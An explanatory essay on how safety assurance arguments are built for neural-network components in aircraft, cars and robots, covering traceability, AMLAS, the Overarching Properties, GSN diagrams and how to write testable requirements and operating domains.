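# Specifiability, explainability, traceability and robustness as assurance arguments for AI components in safety-critical systems

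## Why a learned component is hard to certify

An AI component is the part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions that programmers wrote. In aircraft, cars and trains it is usually a neural network, which computes its outputs through a long series of multiplications and additions. Training adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until the outputs match a large collection of examples. Manufacturers want neural networks mainly for jobs that nobody knows how to program by hand, such as finding a runway in a camera image.

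A system whose mistakes could kill someone needs certification, which means that an authority or an independent assessor must accept that it meets the safety rules for its use. To support this, the developer presents an assurance argument, a structured set of claims that the component or system is acceptably safe, in which each claim rests on sub-claims or evidence. The safety case is the complete document containing the argument, evidence and assumptions for one system in one use, often with the argument shown as a diagram.

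Engineers have decades of practice in assuring conventional software, but their methods transfer badly to neural networks. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026), a paper on requirements for machine learning, gives three reasons: the behaviour is learned, the performance depends on the distribution of the data, and some failure is inherent. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of safety-relevant components from field data, still calls their assurance "a paramount challenge".

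### Hazards, failures and assurance levels

The basic vocabulary comes from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, adopts the standard definitions. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state for a specific hazardous event.

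An annex to the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), gives the example of an industrial mobile robot that shares its floor with people. The moving robot is a hazard, and its safety function is a protective stop. Cameras send images to a neural network, which produces a depth image (a distance for each point in view). Ordinary software turns the depth image into a three-dimensional scene, checks whether anything is too close, and if so stops the motor.

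Engineers also distinguish between faults, errors and failures. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) uses the classic definitions: a fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's state that has gone wrong, and a failure is the moment when the service stops being correct. Suppose the fault is that the robot's training images never showed a worker crouching. The network then places a crouching worker at four metres when the true distance is one, which is the error, and the robot drives on, which is the failure. No part has broken, and under TR 5469 this would be a systematic failure, which engineers can remove only by changing the design or the process behind it.

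Real accidents can look like this too. In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. As Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, recounts, the sensors did pick her up, but the system's classification of her kept changing and resetting in the last five seconds. (It was not the only problem. Uber had also disabled the braking system that the car's manufacturer had installed, in favour of its own.)

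The assurance level sets how rigorously developers must work, based on the harm a failure could cause. Aviation has development assurance levels (DAL) from E (lowest) to A (highest), cars have automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL), and industry and railways have safety integrity levels (SIL). Flight controls are at level A. Delseny and colleagues note that, for a large transport aircraft, no single failure may lead to loss of the function, and the rate of loss may not exceed 10⁻⁹ per hour, or once in roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying. A small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruise altitudes to a pilot is near the bottom of the scale, at level D. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe it in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* as a deliberately low-risk trial.

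When applying the 10⁻⁹ figure, engineers can estimate failure rates for hardware parts, but they do not compute a rate for conventional software. They rely instead on the process used to develop it. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), the final report of an aerospace industry project whose members included Airbus, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), states the underlying assumption that design errors in the software will not contribute to the hazard if developers follow the process for the assigned level.

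### The chain from requirement to code

In civil aviation that process runs from the top down. Engineers write requirements for a function of the aircraft and allocate them first to systems, then to items of hardware and software. Software developers, working to the standard DO-178C, refine their share until each requirement is concrete enough to program. For the robot, one such requirement might be "if the nearest point is closer than the stopping distance, set the stop output within 50 milliseconds". A programmer turns that into a few lines of code, and a tester writes tests from the requirement.

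Developers record the links between requirements and code in both directions, so that a requirement justifies each line of embedded code (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021, *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*). Tracing from requirements to code shows whether every requirement was implemented, and tracing back exposes code that no requirement calls for. Testers also measure structural coverage by running the requirement-based tests and recording which parts of the code they exercise. A branch that no test reached points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there.

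Safety requires that software does what its developers intended and nothing else. According to AVSI, requirement-driven tests and a transparent design together support both claims. The automotive industry takes a similar approach, with cascading requirements, strict management of their traceability, and several levels of testing.

### Where a trained network breaks it

The first difficulty is writing complete requirements. Vidot and colleagues point out that neither text nor modelling techniques can define every way a runway might look across different sensors, weather and light. Developers instead collect millions of images in the hope that they will cover what the written requirement leaves out.

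Delseny and colleagues allow that, in supervised learning, the training data could be considered detailed requirements. AVSI disagrees because the data may be incomplete and nothing guarantees that it represents the possible inputs, which may be infinite in number. For safety purposes, AVSI's objection looks right. A specification has to let someone judge whether the product behaves correctly, and a set of examples gives no basis for judging its behavior on an input the set leaves out. The training data can still supply detail, as long as a higher-level requirement states what the data has to cover.

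Next come the weights. A typical unit in a network computes

y = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x values are its inputs and training has fixed the weights w and the constant b. The code that evaluates this formula is short, and developers can trace it to requirements in the usual way. TR 5469 compares that part of the system to a software library or a compiler, which existing methods can often handle. But the knowledge about people and distances is in the numbers, and no engineer can point to the weight that makes the robot stop for a crouching worker. The links fail in both directions: nobody can show that every requirement is in there somewhere, or that nothing else is.

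(This is a problem with complex models, and not with learning as such. A decision tree also comes from data, yet Delseny and colleagues observe that one can read off its decisions from root to leaf and obtain a comprehensive set of low-level requirements. Where engineers can analyse and verify the learned parameters afterwards, TR 5469 lets them apply existing standards.)

In an old story, a military classifier separated enemy tanks from friendly ones with high accuracy on its test set but did poorly in the field, because the enemy tanks had been photographed on overcast days and the friendly ones on sunny days. AVSI repeats the story as fact, although the essay it cites has "Urban Legend" in the title. Whether or not the story is true, training will settle on any pattern that separates the examples, including one the engineers did not intend.

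Code coverage does not help find such surplus behaviour in a neural network. Conventional code has branches, and a given test takes only some of them. A network runs essentially the same arithmetic on every input, so Bezzecchi and colleagues note that a single test case can reach 100% coverage. Ordinary testing also relies on equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs so alike that one test can stand for all of them. Delseny and colleagues write that it is not yet clear how to define these classes for neural networks, and that any test campaign covers only an infinitesimal part of the input space. Image changes too slight for a person to notice can make the output wrong.

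The remaining evidence is statistical. A frozen network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so calling machine learning "stochastic", as writers often do, can mislead. The uncertainty is about which images the network will receive in service, and how well an error rate measured on a finite sample predicts the rate there. If the robot's network gets one image in ten thousand badly wrong and processes ten images a second, it makes a bad error about every seventeen minutes. Most of these errors would be harmless, because the next image corrects them or nobody is near, but their rate is enormously higher than one failure in a billion hours.

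Delseny and colleagues conclude from this comparison that if the model's uncertainty is well above the acceptable risk, careful engineering of the model cannot close the gap, and the system needs a separate safeguard that does not depend on the model. By the same rule, if the uncertainty and the acceptable risk are similar, developers have to control model errors and engineering mistakes together, and the existing standards suffice by themselves only if the uncertainty is well below the acceptable risk. A network with the robot's invented error rate would need the separate safeguard in any demanding role.

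### Four properties in place of the chain

If the old chain cannot carry the argument, developers need to show something else about the component. Four properties organise most of the work:

- Specifiability is how far developers can write down the component's intended behaviour and limits so that someone can check conformity. Some texts write "specificability".
- Traceability means recorded links from hazards through requirements, data and training to the deployed model and its test results, which a reviewer can follow both ways.
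- Robustness means that the component keeps meeting its requirements when its inputs vary within a stated range. (Its neighbour, generalisation, is performance on inputs from the intended conditions that training did not use.)
- Explainability is the capacity to give a particular person usable and correct information about how the component reaches its outputs. A pilot and an accident investigator will want different things.

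No single authority issued this list. The closest match comes from Vidot and colleagues, who name specifiability, traceability and robustness as the fundamentals that machine learning threatens. They add explainability to restore some of the confidence lost along with traceability. Delseny and colleagues, writing for DEEL, a French-Canadian research programme on dependable and explainable learning, identified seven main challenges, which do not include traceability: probabilistic assessment, resilience, specifiability, data quality and representativeness, explainability, robustness, and verifiability. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, describing its SAFEXPLAIN project, groups explainability and traceability under transparency.

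So the boundaries between these properties are partly a matter of preference, and the terms can have more than one meaning. Delseny and colleagues use "robustness" both for coping with abnormal or unknown inputs and for giving equivalent responses to similar inputs. These two meanings call for quite different evidence. They also consider their longer list of properties collectively necessary but not sufficient.

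### The three stages in TR 5469

TR 5469 arranges properties by where in the making of the component they matter. Its three stages are data acquisition, knowledge induction (training, together with what human experts contribute), and processing and generation of outputs (the trained model at work). For the mobile robot, the Bureau of Indian Standards edition marks the properties that call for analysis at each stage:

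| Property | Data acquisition | Knowledge induction | Processing and outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | yes | yes | yes |
| Domain shift | – | yes | yes |
| Verifiability | – | yes | yes |
| Robustness | yes | – | yes |
| Interpretability | – | yes | yes |
| Explainability | – | yes | – |

Domain shift here means a difference between the training and deployment environments. The table is one worked example, and TR 5469 leaves developers to select properties case by case. This freedom is useful because some entries are debatable. For example, robustness has no mark under knowledge induction, but another annex of TR 5469 recommends adversarial training, which improves robustness by adding deliberately difficult inputs at that stage.

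The developer breaks each property down into items that can be checked. One question under verifiability is how to assess the network's performance. To answer it, the developer defines a correct output and the range of inputs to evaluate, then sets measures for single pixels, whole images, sequences and data sets. Traceability appears only at this lowest level, as documents that map the performance requirements in existing standards to requirements on the network. The resulting acceptance criteria support an overall argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

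TR 5469 is purely informative, so nobody has to comply with it, though Ladkin notes that courts take such documents as a guide to the state of practice. He also objects that TR 5469 describes an AI system as a store of knowledge that conventional software queries, which does not fit a network that directly commands an aircraft's control surfaces.

### Operating conditions, data sets and frozen models

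The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions under which the component is meant to work. Engineers set these conditions down as ranges and categories, which for a runway detector might cover certain airports, approach angles, weather and hours of daylight. The ODD partly replaces the missing specification. Developers who cannot define a runway can still define where and when the detector must find one, and then check whether their images represent those conditions.

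Developers divide the images into three sets. They use training data to adjust the weights and validation data to choose among designs and settings, such as the number of layers. They use test data only for the final measurement, because a set that influenced the design will make performance look better than it is. The names vary. AVSI uses "test" for the data used to check the trained model and "verification" for the data used to check the finished code on its target hardware.

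Almost all current certification work concerns models that developers train by supervised learning, from examples labelled with the right answer, and then freeze. Delseny and colleagues call this a "reasonable first step", and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European and American aviation regulators both start from static models. NASA focused on the same kind of network in a 2024 report on assurance evidence, and The Air Current reports that the first version of the joint aviation standard ARP6983/ED-324 is limited in the same way.

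Labels help because they state the right answer, so errors can be counted. Freezing the weights matters even more, because changing them in service would produce a component that the test results don't cover. AVSI adds that developers would lose configuration control (the record of exactly which version is installed), and that new behaviour could emerge or the system could learn the wrong lesson. It also notes that crews need equipment that behaves consistently for their training and procedures to work.

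In the early 2000s, NASA nevertheless flew an adaptive network in the flight controls of a modified, piloted F-15 over the Mojave Desert. For passenger aircraft, AVSI recommends a slower process in which engineers collect data from service, retrain the model on the ground, verify and validate the new frozen version, and have it certified again before it flies.

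## Structuring the argument for the component

Once a network is frozen, its developers can make claims about a fixed object. A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the detector finds stop signs in fog". Evidence is anything a reviewer can inspect, including test results, design records and mathematical proofs. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. This reasoning takes work because evidence seldom matches the claim exactly. For example, correct answers on ten thousand photographs show that the network can handle those photographs, but the claim is about roads that nobody has photographed yet.

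### Goal Structuring Notation

Developers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A rectangle holds a goal, which is GSN's word for a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. A circle holds a solution, which points to evidence. Elements drawn to the side give context, which specifies what the terms in a goal refer to; assumptions, which the argument relies on without proving; and justifications, which give the reasons for choices.

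The small argument below is about a neural network that finds road signs in a self-driving car's camera images. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through this example at length.

- Goal 1: The detector finds stop signs well enough for the car to stop safely.
  - Context: UK roads, with stated ranges of weather and light.
  - Assumption: The car can stop within 80 metres.
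  - Strategy: Argue over good and bad weather separately.
    - Goal 2: The detector meets its required detection rate on clear days.
      - Solution: Test results on images from clear days.
    - Goal 3: The detector meets the same rate in rain and fog.
      - Solution: Test results on images with rain and fog.

A reader can start at the top and work down, finding the reasons to believe each goal beneath it. The layout also makes gaps easier to spot. For example, Goals 2 and 3 together do not establish Goal 1, because neither covers clear nights.

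Many safety arguments have a similar structure, so safety engineers publish patterns, which are GSN diagrams with placeholders in curly brackets for the details of a particular system. Patterns save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides argument patterns for machine learning and a process for generating the evidence to fill them. The University of York publishes the guidance, which mainly covers networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment. The process has six stages, and at the end of each one, the developers use the documents they have produced to complete a pattern.

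| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | Top claim of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of system, environment and component | Safety requirements for the component | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Safety requirements for the component | ML safety requirements, in terms that developers can test on a model; validation results | The model as developed satisfies the component's safety requirements |
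| 3. Data | ML safety requirements | Data requirements; three data sets; records of how the team made and checked them | The data is sufficient |
| 4. Learning | ML safety requirements; development and internal test data | The model; development log; internal test results | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The model; ML safety requirements; verification data | Verification results and log | The model satisfies each ML safety requirement |
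| 6. Deployment | The model; system safety requirements; descriptions of system and environment | Integration test results; a log of expected errors or of assumptions about deployment | The component still satisfies its safety requirements once deployed |

The patterns join into one tree. The stage 1 claim is at the root and splits into a development branch and a deployment branch, which is stage 6. On the development branch, stage 2 requires showing that the ML safety requirements faithfully express what the system needs and that the model meets them. Developers then divide the ML safety requirements into performance and robustness requirements, and stage 5 supplies test results or proofs for each one.

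Arguments about data and training join the tree differently, because good data and careful training cannot show that the finished model works. Hawkins and colleagues say that the data can only be good enough to make a satisfactory model possible. The data and training arguments therefore attach to "assurance claim points", small black squares that mark where a reader may want more confidence in something the main argument assumes.

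The people who verify the model need to be somewhat independent of the people who build it. Developers have their own data for training and internal testing, and they must not see the verification data, which is used to find realistic ways to make the model fail. If they knew about one troublesome image, they could produce a model that gets that image right but still has the wider weakness. When verification finds a weakness, such as poor performance in fog, the team goes back to collect more foggy images or reconsider the requirements.

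Teams have applied AMLAS to a wildfire alert system, a sepsis treatment adviser and a pedestrian braking system. These projects show that people can follow the process, but Paterson and colleagues say they are still evaluating whether it reliably produces clear safety cases.

### How the top claim hangs from the system

AMLAS begins with the vehicle. Its safety engineers find that missing a stop sign could cause a collision, and decide how many misses per 1,000 miles are acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing by the number of stop signs the car will meet in that distance gives an acceptable probability of missing any one sign. But the camera captures each sign in many frames, and other software combines the results, so the engineers can also work out how many frames the detector has to get right. The car's speed and brakes determine how far away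 it must do so. In the worked example, Paterson and colleagues end up with three requirements:

- The detector finds a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of the frames where one exists within 80 metres.
- The probability of reporting a stop sign that does not exist is below 1% in each frame.
- The detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These numbers make sense only for the system they came from. At 30 frames a second, an error in 1% of frames would mean a phantom stop sign about every three seconds. This is tolerable if the software downstream ignores a sign that appears in a single frame. If someone changed that software, the detector could become dangerous even though its test results stayed the same.

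AMLAS attaches to its top claim the assumption that the system safety process has identified the component's requirements. Only the safety case for the whole vehicle can support this assumption. Paterson and colleagues found that it failed for an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer. Deployment exposed a hazard that the designers had not identified, in which the software classified a sample correctly but marked too little of the tissue. The team had to re-evaluate the hazard analysis.

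Stage 2 restates the requirements in terms developers can measure. The example uses mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects missed signs, false alarms and how well the detector's boxes fit, and sets a minimum of 0.90. This restatement can lose some of the original meaning. A detector that is excellent on most signs but never recognises rusty ones might well score above 0.90, and the car would drive past a rusty sign. The pattern therefore includes a separate goal that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the original ones, which developers support with expert review or simulation.

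### The Overarching Properties

Aviation has an alternative, which asks whether a product possesses three properties that C. Michael Holloway set out in 2019:

- Intent: the behaviour that the developers have defined is correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want.
- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to the defined behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
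- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

The FAA and NASA are considering these Overarching Properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards cannot handle. The most detailed trial so far on a high-risk neural network comes from Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, which researchers at GE wrote for the FAA. (It is research and does not set FAA policy.)

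Their hypothetical system steers an aircraft to the centre of the runway after touchdown. Three cameras, on the nose and both wings, each feed a separate subsystem. In each subsystem a filter removes abnormal images, and a neural network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and its angle to it. A flight management system combines the three estimates and sends commands to the autopilot. Since steering wrongly could be catastrophic, Paul and colleagues assume level A, the highest assurance level. (An earlier trial by the same group was at level D.)

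For each property they write an argument with a set of premises, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Property | What the premises cover |
|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements are correct, complete and verifiable. The development data suits the foreseeable operating conditions and contains no malicious or incorrect samples. Nobody uses the model outside its intended scope. |
| Correctness | The developers train the network appropriately. A logically independent activity verifies it on separate data, first as a trained model and then as installed on the target computer or a suitable substitute. |
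| Innocuity | A safety assessment identifies the component's failure conditions. Requirements on the component, or on equipment downstream, mitigate every one of them. |

The innocuity argument addresses the surplus behaviour that code coverage cannot find. Nobody can identify the part of a neural network responsible for this behaviour, so Paul and colleagues base the argument on failures rather than parts. If the developers have found and dealt with every way the component could contribute to a hazard, then no part of it, required or not, can do unacceptable harm.

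In the paper, even an ordinary wrong answer to an ordinary image counts as a failure condition if it could cause problems at a higher level of the system. The subsystem has nothing to check such an answer against, so the flight management system must do the checking and announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

The argument is only as good as the list of failure conditions, and Paul and colleagues concede that it is hard to prove such a list complete. The cross-check also has a weakness. It catches errors that differ between the subsystems, but if all three run the same network and darkness misleads them in the same way, they will agree on a wrong answer. Darkness was in fact a problem for the network they studied, a small public one that other researchers had trained on about 179,000 simulated images. Its error score was nearly 16 at night and below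 4 in the morning, in the afternoon and under overcast skies. (Paul and colleagues offer the three-way redundancy only as a simple illustration.)

It is impossible to say whether a score of 16 is acceptable, because the score adds squared errors in distance to squared errors in angle and the example requirements set no tolerance for either. They require the network to compute the angle but do not mention the sideways distance, so by themselves they would not satisfy Intent. All the training images came from a camera on the right wing at one simulated airport, although two of the three proposed cameras are elsewhere on the aircraft.

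Paul and colleagues do not attach evidence to the premises, so they offer the structure of a case rather than a finished one. The questions they leave open include how to define an abnormal image for the filter, how to assign a failure probability to a network, how to test whether a data set is representative, and how to detect a network's failures during operation.

### Choosing between them

AMLAS gives developers a sequence of activities and more than thirty named items to produce or use. The Overarching Properties set out what developers must show but leave the method to them, so they must write their own plan, in detail appropriate to the assurance level. An experienced team with an unusual design may prefer that freedom, but a team that has not yet collected its data will probably get more help from AMLAS.

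The choice also depends on who will read the argument. AMLAS is not tied to one industry and produces a safety case, which assessors in many fields already know how to read. The arguments for the runway system assume "hybrid certification", in which the neural network is certified using the Overarching Properties and the rest of the aircraft can be certified under existing standards such as DO-178C. This suits an aviation company that already uses those standards for everything else.

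AMLAS has no single claim that corresponds to innocuity. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to look for hazardous behaviour that emerges during development and to predict the model's errors before deployment, but in different stages, so a reviewer has to put the results together. Developers could use both approaches. The logs and verification results from AMLAS would be evidence for many of the Correctness premises, and an innocuity argument would bring the checks on unwanted behaviour into one place.

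### What each of the four properties does

Specifiability matters because the specification defines the claim. In the AMLAS verification pattern, the top goal is "{ML safety requirement} is satisfied", which can't be tested until someone replaces the placeholder with an actual requirement. The runway network's error score has the same problem.

Traceability ties the evidence to the item that will actually run. In the stop-sign example, the developers train the network with one software library and deploy it with a lighter one that stores the weights less precisely. The original test results then describe a slightly different network from the one in the car. The developers need records of which version produced which results, and they have to repeat the verification on the deployed hardware. (The word has another meaning in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024),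 where a system is traceable if an auditor can follow the chain of causes from input to output. That describes the network and not its records.)

Robustness directly supports the top claim. If the requirements include a certain level of fog and the detector's score drops below 0.90 in that fog, the detector has failed a safety requirement and the top claim is false.

Explainability usually supports the safety argument indirectly, because a detector can meet every requirement without anyone understanding how. A heat map of the pixels that influenced the network does not change how many signs it misses, but it might show that the network relied on the pole and ignored the sign, which would be a good reason to distrust its test results. The heat map could also be wrong, since *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* cautions that an explanation may not reflect what caused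 the output. Developers can also build a safety case without such explanations, as in the pedestrian braking case, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), whose models do not actively explain their outputs.

The exception is a system whose user acts on the explanation. Hawkins and colleagues describe an eye-disease system that maps the retina as part of its diagnosis, and clinicians can use the map to understand the reasons for the result. If the safety case relies on clinicians to catch mistakes, a map they cannot interpret is a safety problem. AMLAS therefore allows interpretability as a safety requirement, but only where developers can clearly link it to a safety outcome.

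*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) instead supports the top claim that a network is sufficiently safe with parallel claims about reliability, robustness, interpretability and other properties. SAFEXPLAIN seems to favour a similar structure, since CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists one of its reports under the title "Specificability, explainability, traceability, and robustness proof-of-concept and argumentation".

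Parallel claims normally all have to hold. A stop-sign detector that failed the interpretability claim would therefore count as unsafe however rarely it made a mistake, even though its output goes to other software and no driver ever sees an explanation. Zhao and colleagues propose to measure interpretability by how often the network's explanations agree with a human's, but a detector's score on that measure would not establish whether it misses too many signs. Zhao and colleagues also depart from the parallel layout in practice by using proofs of robustness as evidence for the reliability claim.

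York's patterns have changed on this point. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, an earlier version of the approach, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues listed "performant, robust, interpretable" together as desirable qualities of a model. The list was part of an argument for confidence in the model and did not directly support the main safety claim. AMLAS later made robustness requirements compulsory and left interpretability optional.

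"Explainability First!", a contribution to the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), presents a more direct challenge. It takes the viewpoint of external safety assessors, but much of it is about traceability, which it describes as the backbone of the evidence in a safety case, and about how far developers must trace critical requirements into a learned system to explain why it is safe. Assessors need someone to explain the safety case to them, but that does not mean they need an explanation of every output of the network.

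### Why a list of safety measures is not enough

Many of the claims in AMLAS contain the word "sufficient", and developers must justify how much is sufficient. Suppose the stop-sign team has balanced its images across types of sign, added simulated fog to the training data, and tested until the images had activated 95% of the network's units (a measure called neuron coverage, which is a rough substitute for code coverage). These measures may well help, but nobody knows how many missed signs each one prevents, so the team cannot use them to show that the car will miss few enough. They may also fail to address a weakness that nobody has thought of.

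*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods, similarly concludes that neither the methods it reviews nor their future extensions will make a system safe by themselves. Paterson and colleagues also list the safety justification for their own data criteria (relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance) as an open question.

A partial remedy is to state in the argument what would count as enough. Picardi and colleagues equate safety with keeping the risk of harm as low as reasonably practicable, which means developers keep adding safety measures until the next one would cost far more than it is worth. This gives them a rule for when to stop, but a team could do everything reasonable and still have a dangerous detector because the technology is not good enough yet. The argument therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as the rate at which a careful human driver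 misses stop signs. Training records can help show that the team did what was reasonable, but showing that the detector is within the limit requires results on independent data, with a stated level of statistical confidence.

Zhao and colleagues try to connect the safety measures to such a limit. They use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), which for an image classifier is the chance that it misclassifies the next image in a way that matters for safety. In a simplified case, every possible image is a point on a line, and each is equally likely to occur. A verification tool can prove that the network's answer stays the same within a certain distance of a tested image. If the stretches proven stable cover all but a fraction ε of the line, and the answers within them are right, then the pfd is at most ε.

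The proof could still mislead, because the tool might have a bug or the right answer might change partway along a stretch. The assessors therefore hold the result with a degree of confidence θ, written as

Pr(pfd ≤ ε) = θ

They then use conservative Bayesian inference to update this belief as the system accumulates operating experience. Ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a complete starting belief about every possible failure rate, but this method needs only a partial one, such as the statement above, and fills in the rest with whatever makes the prediction worst.

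This quantifies at least one safety measure, but Zhao and colleagues have no comparable calculation for data collection or training. They can say which kind of error an activity is meant to reduce (training should bring the network closer to the best one its architecture allows) but not by how much. The value of θ also depends on expert judgement, and they regard how to set it rigorously as an open problem. The standard calculations also assume that the mix of inputs stays constant, so months of faultless driving in summer would add little support to a claim about driving in winter.

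## Writing a specification the component can be held to

A single score, such as the stop-sign detector's mean average precision, is a poor safety requirement because nobody can tell from it which failures the car can tolerate.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins (2025), in *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, ask for safety requirements that are comprehensive, accurate, unambiguous and testable. They also find that AMLAS offers little detailed help with writing such requirements or judging whether they are good enough. For a learned component, a specific requirement meets five conditions:

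- It applies to a stated part of the ODD.
- It is unambiguous, so that two competent testers would reach the same verdict on the same case.
- It is measurable with a number of tests that the team can afford.
- Together with the other requirements, it is complete enough to cover every known way for the component to contribute to harm.
- Someone can name the hazard that arises if the component breaks it.

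### From a score to a requirement

Suppose a team is building a pedestrian detector for a city car and writes, "The detector shall achieve 94% mean average precision." A more specific version, with invented numbers, might be:

> On roads with a limit of 50 km/h, in daylight or street lighting and in no more than moderate rain (4 mm an hour), the detector shall report each person on the carriageway who is 10 to 40 metres ahead and at least half visible. It shall do so in at least 10 of any 15 consecutive frames. It may fall short in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. (Hazard: the car does not brake for a person in its path.)

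| Element | New wording | What "94%" left open |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A person on the carriageway | Which people matter |
| Range | 10 to 40 metres | Whether the car has room to stop |
| Conditions | Road type, light, rain, visibility | Whether good results by day make up for bad ones at night |
| Error type | A missed person | The mix of misses and false alarms |
| Time window | 10 of any 15 frames | Whether misses are scattered or consecutive |
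| Threshold | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters | How often a dangerous failure may happen |

The time window matters because different patterns of misses can produce the same per-frame detection rate. A detector that finds people in 90% of frames might miss everyone in every tenth frame, which the braking software can easily handle, or it might miss one person in ten completely. At 30 frames a second, a 15-frame window lasts half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres.

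The team must also be able to test the threshold. About 3,000 independent encounters without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A limit of one in a million would take about three million encounters, so the engineers might be better off adding a second sensor and setting a looser limit for the detector. They also need a separate requirement for false alarms, since a car that brakes when no one is there could be hit from behind.

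*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) derives requirements like this from a hazard analysis of the situations in the ODD. It proposes that the specification for pedestrians list what the system must perceive, such as pose, movement and activity, and what could make that harder, such as poor light, clothing or an obstructed view. The specification would then set a detection range for each scenario, with limits on uncertainty and timing.

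A requirement can contain a number and still be ambiguous. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a component that must identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. In machine learning, accuracy usually means the share of all answers that are right, including correct reports that nobody is there. If only 5% of the images contain a person, a detector that never reports anyone is 95% accurate and passes. (The example is only an illustration, and Hawkins and colleagues themselves warn against relying on a single measure.)

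Recall, the share of people present that the detector finds, avoids this problem. But Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that high recall does not translate directly into safe operation, because safety depends heavily on the situation. Missing someone on the far pavement lowers recall as much as missing someone in front of the car. Similarly, Hawkins and colleagues note that reading a 40 mph sign as 30 is less serious than reading it as 70, though each counts as one error.

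### What counts as a pedestrian

*Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components* gives the pedestrian as an example of a concept that is hard to specify, and Delseny and colleagues try to define it. They start from a dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which excludes wheelchair users. Changing "pedestrian" to "person" includes them, but "person" then needs a definition. The dictionary gives "human", which is no easier to recognise in an image. The definitions keep depending on other undefined words, so they never reach anything that a program could check.

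Delseny and colleagues add that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness. It causes more trouble in machine learning because the concept is so far removed from the data, in this case pixel values.

Safety engineers can shorten the chain by asking what the definition is for. A braking system is meant to avoid injuring people, so they could require it to detect any person on the carriageway, whether walking, lying down, riding or pushing something. This includes a wheelchair user and a woman walking her bicycle. Labellers would still need rules for a reflection in a shop window or a pair of legs visible beneath a van.

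Delseny and colleagues rely on the data to specify whatever the written requirements still leave out, though they warn that the data may also introduce unexpected behaviour. They conclude that the dataset must count as part of the specification and meet the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency as the written requirements.

The data then both defines correct behaviour and tests for it, so testing can miss errors in the data. If the labellers leave wheelchair users unmarked in both the training and test images, the network learns to ignore wheelchair users and still gets a perfect score, because the test labels have the same omission. Delseny and colleagues do not resolve this problem. They want developers to judge the data against the specification, but they also make the data part of the specification.

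To avoid this circularity, the team needs a written definition that takes precedence over the data, and labellers who apply it to the test images without seeing the training labels. Even then, the labels will vary. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and were on average only 81% consistent with their own earlier answers. A structured labelling tool improved consistency.

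### Writing down the operating conditions

Developers have more control over the ODD, because they choose where the component will work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) defines an ODD for PYCASX, an experimental system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. The systems it imitates look up their advice in very large precalculated tables. PYCASX compresses these tables with neural networks, one for vertical advice and another for horizontal advice.

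Werner and colleagues follow guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which asks for one description of the conditions for the whole system and a more detailed ODD for the learned component. In both, they give each attribute a range, a unit, and a mark that includes or excludes it. For the networks they add the distribution of values and the sensor that supplies them. These are some of their entries:

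| Attribute | Whole system | Vertical network |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft | Replaced by height relative to the other aircraft, −10,000 to 10,000 ft |
| Vertical rate of each aircraft | −5,000 to 5,000 ft/min | Same |
| Horizontal airspeed | 0 to 600 knots | Omitted |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | – | 0 to 60 s |
| Vertical rate the pilot's own aircraft can achieve | At least 2,000 ft/min | Same |
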